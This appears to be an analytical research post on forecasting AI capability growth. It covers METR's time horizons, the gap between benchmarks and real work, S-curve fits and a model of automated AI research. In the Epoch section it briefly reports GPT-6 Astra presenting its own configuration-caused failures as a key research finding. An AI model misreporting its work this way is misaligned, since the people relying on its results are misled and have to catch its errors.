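Progress on both measures sped up in 2024, but the two may share a distortion, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. That year companies introduced reasoning models, and researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did. METR's suite has a similar division, between tasks that take one step and tasks that take many. If a model's success rate on each step goes from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a 20-step task goes from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement could therefore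 look like a speed-up as models moved from one-step tasks to many-step ones. This might explain some of the speed-up in 2024, but it does not explain the fast growth of 2026 well, because the leading models had made that move long before.

### What a forecast needs from its scale

A forecaster can accept most of this and still make a forecast, because a forecast needs only a stable link between the measure and the outcome of interest. If R is the level needed for automated research, replacing hours with logarithms, index points or test scores changes the value of R and every other value on the scale, but the curve still reaches R on the same day.

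The choice of scale affects what counts as the trend continuing. METR's time horizon went from about 5 hours in November 2025 to about 40 a year later. It would reach a working month of 167 hours in summer 2030 if it grew by another 35 hours every year, but in summer 2027 if it kept doubling at the recent pace. The argument for doubling is that the trend has been roughly straight on a logarithmic axis since 2019. A forecaster who had added a fixed number of minutes each year would have been far too low every time. This regularity in a measurement is not a law about intelligence, but forecasters often have nothing better.

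The objection to the scale therefore defeats claims such as "AI became twice as capable this year", but not forecasts of when AI will automate research, as long as benchmark scores track the ability to do research. Testing whether they do requires data on real work.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a code change for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, maintainers decide whether to accept a change, and they consider more than whether it passes the tests.

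In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to avoid counting the reviewers' inconsistency against the models.

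Even with that allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers objected to some changes over style and project conventions, and to others because they broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

Measured in time horizons, this gap is moderate. On a success curve like METR's, where the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a fall from 62% to 38% corresponds to a horizon about a third as long. That is 1.6 doublings, or six months of progress at the recent pace. The models also had only one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the faults and doesn't claim the models can't write acceptable code.

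The gap may be widening, though METR calls the evidence weak. The models' scores with maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only record-setting models are included, and in one of the three projects the maintainer scores rose faster. The study also can't show how the gap varies with task length, because the human solutions changed only about 17 lines of code on average.

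### Fifteen minutes at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published data on the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. It took a random 2% of their conversations from January to July, estimated how long a person would need for each task, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

The agents did better in July than in January, but they still needed a lot of steering. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Naam looked at how often agents succeeded without intervention, which was 86% of the time on tasks of less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates from OpenAI's chart that this rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes. OpenAI's text doesn't give a task length for 80% success.

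Naam compares this with an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's kind of task, which is 16 times as long. Naam estimated the four hours from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on the published index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. METR did measure an 80% horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which would make the gap twelvefold.

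Naam admits that this is not a like-for-like comparison. METR's times come from people new to each task, who can need 5 to 18 times as long as someone who maintains the code. OpenAI doesn't say whose speed its estimates are based on. If they are based on a researcher who already knows the project, 15 minutes of that person's time could equal 75 minutes to four and a half hours by METR's measure, which could explain most or all of the gap.

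The word "unaided" also complicates the comparison. A researcher who sees an agent heading the wrong way will correct it to save ten minutes, even if the agent would have recovered by itself. METR's agents never get that help, so a slow recovery counts as a success. METR also tests one model at a time with a generous budget, while Naam's figure is an average over seven months of work with whatever models and settings the researchers were using.

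Some differences instead make OpenAI's agents look better than they are. Researchers probably withhold many tasks that they expect an agent to fail, and the cases with an uncertain outcome may include failures that nobody noticed. The size of these effects is unknown, so 16 is better read as a rough guess at the gap than as a measurement.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

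A model that meets 65% of the requirements can have done less than 65% of the job, because the models tended to meet the easier requirements. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone has to catch a mistake like that, which may take a good part of the time the agent saved.

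In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models had met the employee standard either. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it on the index but scored 17 points lower on Epoch's work, so models with similar capability scores can evidently differ considerably in how well they do real work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from another Epoch test.

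These results come from one small organisation, which wrote the tasks and did the grading. AI does take over some of the work, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. A strict standard can hide progress until a model meets the last few requirements, at which point the AI takes over the task rather suddenly.

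### METR and its critics

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the harshest published criticism of the time horizon, argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from it. Witkin points out that in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which are the ones most like ordinary work. About a third of the longer software tasks may have had public solutions that the models could have seen in training. METR also recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional contacts and used only about three successful attempts per task. It paid participants by the hour, and even with bonuses for speed, a typical participant could earn more by working slowly.

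Many readers answered Witkin that inflated task times would move the whole curve up without changing its slope. Witkin replies that the errors needn't be uniform. A specialist might cut an eight-hour task to one hour but could save little on a ten-second task, so the long tasks may be the most overstated. If so, true growth is slower than the chart shows. Some of Witkin's other evidence suggests the opposite. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That inflates short tasks by more than long ones and makes growth look slower than it is.

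METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, answers criticisms of this kind. Kwa mainly argues that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. Calculation supports this for the long trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If METR had overstated the lengths of the longest tasks fivefold relative to the shortest, the true range would be about 11 doublings, and a measured doubling time of seven months should have been eight and a half. The evidence for the recent acceleration is weaker because it depends on a narrower range of tasks. Kwa cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who warns that errors in the estimated lengths of the untimed long tasks could distort the measured acceleration.

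Kwa concedes several limits to METR's time horizon estimates. The interval METR gave Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over twenty, reflected real uncertainty, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, so it is hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overstate real-world performance.

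The 50% horizon is also a poor guide to delegation. Some tasks are worth delegating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. When the horizon doubles, the agent may need help half as often, but its mistakes are probably more complicated and take longer to sort out, so the work left for people doesn't halve.

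Very long horizons are hard to define. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most projects that last months involve colleagues. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. Kwa thinks the tasks provide no basis for choosing between these meanings. He still stands by the long-run slope and by its extrapolation to a one-month horizon around 2030 on software and research tasks like METR's.

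### Does the gap grow with the length of the task?

If the gap between performance on tests and on real work stays the same as tasks get longer, it might only delay the predicted result, but if the gap grows, it might make the forecast wrong.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose an agent makes fatal mistakes at a steady rate λ for every hour that the task would take a person. It finishes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt), so its 50% horizon is

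h = ln 2 / λ

Now suppose that an hour of real work offers 16 times as many chances to fail as an hour of benchmark work. A model's time horizon on real work would then be one-sixteenth of its benchmark horizon, however good the model is. Both horizons would double at the same rate, with real work log₂ 16 = 4 doublings behind. That is a delay of about 14 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or 28 months at the older one of seven months.

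Long projects may be harder per hour than short ones, however, because they depend more on colleagues, on aims that nobody wrote down, and on earlier decisions. If the extra risk in real work grows in proportion to t^c, then

real horizon ∝ (benchmark horizon)^(1/(1 + c))

and real work has a doubling time 1 + c times as long as the benchmark's. With c = 0 the gap is constant. With c = 1 progress in real work takes twice as long per doubling, and the gap keeps widening.

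The table applies this to a horizon of one working month, starting from 40 hours on METR's tasks in November 2026 and a current gap of 16.

| Gap between benchmark and real work | Doubling time of 3.6 months | Doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Summer 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Constant, 16-fold | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Growing, c = 1 | Summer 2030 | End of 2033 |

In the last row, the gap would be more than a thousandfold by the time AI systems could do a month of real work, and the benchmark chart would have become nearly useless as a guide well before then.

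Some evidence favours a constant gap, such as the similar trends that METR found in other fields. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* also acknowledges that results within the original suite were fairly consistent across levels of messiness. But the same post explains that this evidence is limited because the tasks were all less messy than research. On METR's 16-point scale of messiness, they averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

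A reader commenting on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that self-contained tests will represent real work less well as tasks get longer, because most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. Models do perform poorly on long projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from multi-week projects, with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. Stronger models tended to fail in less obvious ways than weaker ones, by missing details that a person would find only by combining several sources.

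A low score at one date can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, though, and scores on real work do rise. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeds on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

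The only hint of a trend on research tasks comes from OpenAI's internal data. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but they include tasks on which a person intervened. For unaided work, Naam finds that July's results were similar to the average for the whole period, with an 80% horizon still at about 15 minutes. If this horizon had kept pace with the benchmark horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, it would have been nearly twice as long in July as in April, the middle of the period.

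This is weak evidence that the gap is growing. Researchers increasingly used agents during those months, so the average is weighted towards the later months and should be closer to July's figure. They also began to give the agents harder work, which could hide a real improvement. And Naam read the horizon off a chart, so a moderate rise would be easy to miss.

If the 80% horizon really is stuck, it is probably because agents fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misunderstanding what the researcher wanted. Being able to work for longer wouldn't fix these failures, and they matter for automated research because one system has to carry out many such tasks in a row and notice for itself when one has gone wrong. OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing each new model's unaided success rate at every task length and stating whose working speed its estimates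 assume.

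## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

Even if METR's time horizon tracks abilities that matter for AI research, it could be levelling off, and several people have looked for a bend in METR's data. The best-known attempt is the Wharton curve, which Alexander ranks first among slowdowns called too early. *Position* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, presents the curve and argues that AI capabilities are not growing exponentially even over short periods. The next few AI releases refuted only one of the paper's two models, although Alexander treats the curve as a blunder.

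### A midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models that METR had measured. METR had reported that such a fit puts the inflection point far in the future. Using newer data, Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve still rises after that date, but by fewer minutes each month.

The inflection date implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. A midpoint of about 100 minutes implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR's revised suite gives higher figures for the same months, which would put the ceiling at about five hours.

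Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The ICML version has a blunter title than the February 2026 draft but the same modest aim. In it, they also call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### How they counted errors

The curve minimises the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so the two methods weight errors very differently. Suppose a curve predicts double GPT-4's true horizon of 5.4 minutes and overshoots GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's true horizon of 173 minutes by 10%. The 10% error counts ten times as much as the doubling if errors are squared in minutes, but the doubling counts about fifty times as much as the 10% error if they are squared in logarithms.

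There is some reason to give recent models more weight, since we can't learn much about 2026 from GPT-2. But the newest measurements are also the least certain. For example, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is very wide.

A fit in raw minutes therefore depends heavily on a few noisy points at the end. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the horizon doubled about every eight months, which looks like a mild slowdown. Ending the comparison at Opus 4.5, released the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a doubling time of four and a half months. Changing the tasks has a similar effect. From o3 to GPT-5, the doubling time was almost seven months on METR's original suite and four and a half on its revised one. In January 2026, shortly before the paper appeared, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months,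 which is a doubling every three and a half months.

Ge and colleagues also compared the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so if both are fitted to minimise the same kind of error, the best logistic curve can never fit worse than the best exponential. A smaller error is therefore no evidence of a ceiling unless the improvement is larger than one extra parameter would bring by chance. METR's line, unlike the logistic curve, was fitted to minimise errors in logarithms, which puts it at a disadvantage when errors are compared in minutes. Ge and colleagues list both problems among their limitations and call the comparison unfair.

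### The models that came next

A fairer test compares the curve with models that were not used to fit it. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. METR's corrected estimate for the model is 11 hours 59 minutes, more than three times the lower of the two possible ceilings and more than twice the higher one.

Opus 4.6 was also close to the limit of what METR could measure. In a March note for METR, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the organization, found that the estimate depends a good deal on choices in the analysis.

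One problem is that METR's horizon estimate depends on the shape of the curve it fits to success rates. The logistic formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task of a minute or two, but models occasionally do. Fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry tried counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This made Opus 4.6's record strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curve shapes gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

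A few tasks can also change the horizon estimate a lot. Most of METR's tasks are private, but about 15% are public, including five on AI research from a set called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 did extremely well on four of them. On one, which involves training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Barry suspects the result mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

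The task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's unmeasured estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the horizon of any model strong enough to solve them. To estimate this effect, Barry added random errors to the lengths, recorded how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to lengths with no errors. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to roughly seven to eight hours on the full suite, and to a little over five on private tasks alone. He warns against relying on these figures because the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

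The table compares the range of estimates with the two ceilings, rounded to 200 and 300 minutes.

| Measurement | Time horizon | Multiple of a 200-minute ceiling | Multiple of a 300-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks, lowest estimate after correcting for noise | 5 h 9 min | 1.5 | 1.0 |
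| Mythos Preview (early), lower end of interval | 8.5 h | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Mythos Preview (early), central estimate | 16 h | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Opus 4.6 alone did not quite settle the matter, because the least favourable analysis puts its time horizon level with the higher ceiling. Mythos Preview settled it, since even the lower end of its interval is well above both ceilings. The model METR tested was also probably weaker than the one Anthropic launched. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* explains that METR had a version from February or March, and that AISI later found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some cybersecurity tests. Based on Anthropic's capability index, the launch version should have had a horizon of about 40 hours, far beyond what the suite could measure.

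So growth did not pass its inflection point in June 2025. But Barry's corrections make the recent acceleration less certain. They lower the estimates for Opus 4.5 and later models and barely change the earlier ones. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, METR's published figures imply a doubling time of about three and a half months. Applying the noise correction to the full suite lengthens it to five and a half months. Errors of this kind inflate the newest results most, so they could hide the beginning of a slowdown.

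### Several S-curves multiplied together

The paper's other model treats capability as the product of two factors, the ability of the base model and the improvement from training it to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. The fit puts the inflection point for base models on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The inflection point for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026, four months after the draft appeared. Under this model, base models were already improving more slowly by 2025, and reasoning has driven most of the gains since.

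Ge and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a more general case. Take k identical logistic curves, each starting a fixed interval α after the one before, and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function. They prove that, if the curves are far enough apart, then while j of them have passed their midpoints and the rest have not,

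(1/20) × e^(−α(k−j)(k−j+1)/2) ≤ f(x) ≤ e^(−α(k−j)(k−j−1)/2)

These bounds rise by a large factor each time another curve passes its midpoint. Once the last curve has passed its midpoint, f lies between a quarter and 1, so it can at most quadruple. The product can therefore look like an exponential for a long time and then have little room left to grow.

The growth rate shows why. A single logistic curve grows at a proportional rate of 1 − σ, the share of its ceiling that it has yet to cover. When quantities are multiplied, their proportional growth rates add, so

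growth rate of f = [1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

The growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of S-curves that have not yet flattened. With three curves and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time rises to six months when one has flattened and to twelve when two have. Growth stops when the third flattens. Each stage is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and someone who has seen only one stage can't tell how many remain.

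Every term in the formula's sum can only shrink, so a product of this kind can slow down but never speed up. The theorem shows how exponential growth could hide an approaching plateau, but it doesn't explain why METR's trend sped up in 2024. A model with two S-curves can speed up only if one of them starts from a floor above zero, and in the theorem neither does. Such a floor would make sense for reasoning, since AI models that don't reason can still do some tasks.

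Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview don't count against the two-part model, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. The model also assumes that no new breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. Ge and colleagues leave the likelihood of such a breakthrough for people who know the technology to judge. Alexander would answer with Lindy's law, which says to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

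The model does make a testable prediction. If the product of the two curves is the time horizon itself, the reasoning part can at most double after June 2026 and the base part has little growth left, so the ceiling is about twice the horizon at that time. METR's latest measurement, for Mythos Preview, had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so the ceiling could be between 17 and 110 hours. The working week that METR's November update gives for the newest models falls inside that range. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 110 hours in spring 2027, and this version of the plateau will have failed too.

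### How far an S-curve falls short

Better statistics can't fully remove the difficulty of spotting a plateau in advance. A short calculation shows how large it is.

A logistic curve H(t) with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection point t₀ starts out almost identical to the exponential

E(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

Dividing the logistic formula by this one gives

H/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − H/K

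The shortfall, as a fraction of what the exponential would have reached, is therefore

(E − H) / E = H/K

The percentage by which the curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. The table shows the corresponding delays for the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

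| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall | Doublings behind the exponential | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 2 days |
| 10% | 10% | 0.15 | 17 days |
| 25% | 25% | 0.42 | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 3.6 months |
| 75% | 75% | 2 | 7 months |
| 90% | 90% | 3.3 | 12 months |

METR's interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of six and a half. Suppose that the central estimate of 16 hours is correct and that we know the original exponential exactly. The exponential would have to predict more than 55 hours to fall outside the interval. At that point, the estimate would be 71% below the prediction, which means that the S-curve would already have reached 71% of its ceiling and its doubling time would have risen from 3.6 months to about a year. A single measurement this imprecise can confirm a slowdown that is well under way, but it can't help predict one.

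A series of models is better than a single model for detecting a bend in the trend. Most of the uncertainty in METR's intervals comes from the choice of tasks, and every model attempts largely the same tasks, so comparisons between models are more precise than the intervals suggest. But a forecaster has to estimate the exponential's slope from the same data used to look for a bend, and a slightly lower slope will fit much of its early part.

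The ceiling is even harder to estimate. By the formula above, it equals the present horizon divided by the shortfall. If a forecaster measures a shortfall of 10%, give or take nine percentage points, the ceiling could be anywhere from about five to a hundred times the present horizon. Growth would visibly slow within months under the lowest ceiling, but under the highest the exponential would stay very accurate for about a year and a half, by which time the horizon would be about 24 times as long as it is now.

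Neither side of the debate knows where the ceiling is. A straight line on METR's chart rules out a ceiling close to the present level, but not one ten times higher. A slowdown would also come with little warning. At the recent pace, an S-curve takes about eleven months to go from a tenth of its ceiling, where the bend is barely visible, to the midpoint, where its growth rate has halved.

### Tests on later data

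A flexible curve can always fit the past, so forecasters prefer to test curves on data not used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with four measures of capability: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. For METR's horizon, they first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and checked the predictions against later models, then added the next model and repeated the process. They ranked the curves mainly by how well each predicted the six months after the last model in the fit. To see whether a ranking was fragile, they removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

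Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they first appeared and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that accelerate continuously predicted each measure about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

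The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change. The three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically. Two of them may also share a measurement flaw, as Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

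This is better evidence than a fit to past data, but it can't exclude an S-curve, because none of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling. Six of them can only hold steady or accelerate. The winning pair of lines also depends partly on hindsight, because a forecaster in January 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to and no way of knowing they would soon matter. The split described the data well once both kinds of model existed, but nobody could have used it to predict the jump.

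Epoch AI found the same break in the data as Ge and colleagues, and both attribute it to reasoning. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the models after the break, while Ge and colleagues drew an S-curve. The data up to spring 2026 didn't favour the S-curve, but they covered too short a period to rule out a bend that summer.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, February 2026) compares four shapes for the growth of AI ability: a straight line (which corresponds to an exponential time horizon), two curves that accelerate, and one that levels off at a ceiling. Moss applied the methods psychologists use to score exams to METR's results, estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. By a standard measure, all four shapes predicted left-out results almost equally well.

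Their forecasts differed widely. For a horizon of 125 years of human work, the straight line gave an average date of July 2032, and one of the accelerating curves gave December 2029. The saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of even one month. Moss also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data did nothing to narrow down that date.

Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019, and that he expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating curve to fit the whole period best. When Moss repeated the analysis with the older models included, the four shapes scored even closer together, though none fit the sharp upward bend around 2024 very well. Someone who prefers one of these forecasts therefore has to justify it with knowledge about chips, algorithms or the effects of AI on research that comes from outside METR's chart.

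### A new analysis of the same tasks

The most thorough statistical check of METR's plot came out in October 2026. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to do it.

They estimate the shape from the data. Their main statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, which depends on human time through a flexible curve and also varies between families of similar tasks. The model also accounts for dependence between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Running an agent eight times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

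To test the approach, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their model did better than the best version of METR's method on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. For the strongest AI models, the two methods give nearly the same success curves.

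The overall trend held up when Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability and compared them with METR's time horizons. The two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Neither method uses release dates to estimate a model's ability, so the fitting can't have produced the steady rise over time. They say explicitly that they don't dispute the exponential growth, but they tested how METR measures each model and did not compare an exponential with an S-curve.

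Their result also makes a plateau harder to identify. The relationship between human time and difficulty is known only for tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay the same for longer ones. If difficulty barely rises between one-week and one-month tasks, the time horizon would shoot up while ability improved at its usual pace. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, the horizon would appear to level off even though models were improving as fast as before. To tell a slowdown in AI progress from a steeper rise in task difficulty, METR would need to publish estimates of ability alongside the horizons from its new, longer suite.

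## Do gains from automated research outrun diminishing returns?

METR's data can't show whether the trend will speed up or slow down, but knowledge of what drives progress might. AI systems now help to build their successors, so each improvement can make the next one come sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. An equation from the economics of innovation shows which effect is stronger.

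### The feedback equation

Let S stand for the level of AI software. When S doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. Let R stand for the research input, which combines researchers, human or AI, with the chips they use for experiments. Then

growth rate of S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures the benefit of more research. If a is 0.6, doubling R makes software improve 1.5 times as fast, and not twice as fast, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures diminishing returns. If b is 0.5, then each time S doubles, the same amount of research produces growth only 71% as fast as before. (Whitfill and colleagues used this equation in their work on compute slowdowns, with experiment compute as the only research input.)

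In the past, R grew because companies hired people and bought chips. Automated research makes it depend on S as well, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. If the whole research input rises in step with S, the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

Growth speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if b is greater than a. If they are equal, S grows exponentially.

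Suppose the first doubling of S takes 12 months. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or 7%, with each doubling, so the second doubling takes 11.2 months and the tenth takes 6.4. If b is 0.75 instead, the second takes 13.3 months and the tenth takes 30.6. Ten doublings take seven and a half years with b = 0.5 and almost 17 with b = 0.75. But after two doublings the cases are only about two months apart, so an outside observer would need to wait for several more doublings to tell them apart.

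Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinity, because infinitely many ever-shorter doublings would fit into 15 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can happen only if the generation time, the time taken to complete the loop once, falls rapidly towards zero. Research that depends on a three-month training run can't complete the loop in a week. But in this example, each doubling takes longer than three months until software is about a million times as efficient as at the start, so whether the first few doublings get shorter matters much more than what happens at infinity.

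### When the chips are fixed

More efficient software supplies more AI researchers, but they still need chips for their experiments. To see the effect, split the research input into labour L and experiment compute E, with the weights from the formula that Tadepalli used:

R = L^0.55 × E^0.45

If L rises in step with S while E stays fixed, R rises only as S^0.55, and the exponent in the growth equation becomes 0.55a − b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the exponent is −0.17, so the loop that was speeding up now slows down, even though the researchers are just as good and ideas are no harder to find. If extra labour can't replace experiments at all, R stops growing and the exponent is −b.

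The table takes a = 0.6 throughout, with a first doubling of 12 months.

| Assumptions | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, labour and compute rise with S | 11.2 months | 9.1 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| b = 0.75, labour and compute rise with S | 13.3 months | 18.2 months | 30.6 months | 16.7 years |
| b = 0.5, compute fixed, labour partly replaces it | 13.5 months | 19.2 months | 34.7 months | 18 years |
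| b = 0.5, compute fixed, labour can't replace it | 17 months | 48 months | 272 months | 75 years |

Companies are still buying chips quickly, and more efficient training reduces the compute that some experiments need, which has the same effect as adding compute. The last two rows therefore represent harsher conditions than the present ones. They bear only on whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without a growing supply of hardware.

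### Harder ideas need not stop the loop

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. In the equation, this means b is greater than zero, which few people on either side would dispute. But the loop slows only if b is greater than a (or greater than 0.55a, with fixed chips).

The ratio a/b can be estimated from history. If software has grown at a steady rate, growth in research input must have just offset the diminishing returns, so

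a/b = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase, often cited as proof of severe diminishing returns, works out to only about 7% a year over some four decades. The number of components on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a growth rate about five times as high. If chips had been able to do the work of chip designers, and nothing else had held back progress, chips would have improved at an accelerating rate.

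Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same ratio for AI and collect the numbers needed to calculate it. They measure growth in research input as the average of growth in staff and computing power, weighted by each one's share of spending. If staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, and computing power accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, then R grows about threefold a year. These values are plausible given the estimates they list.

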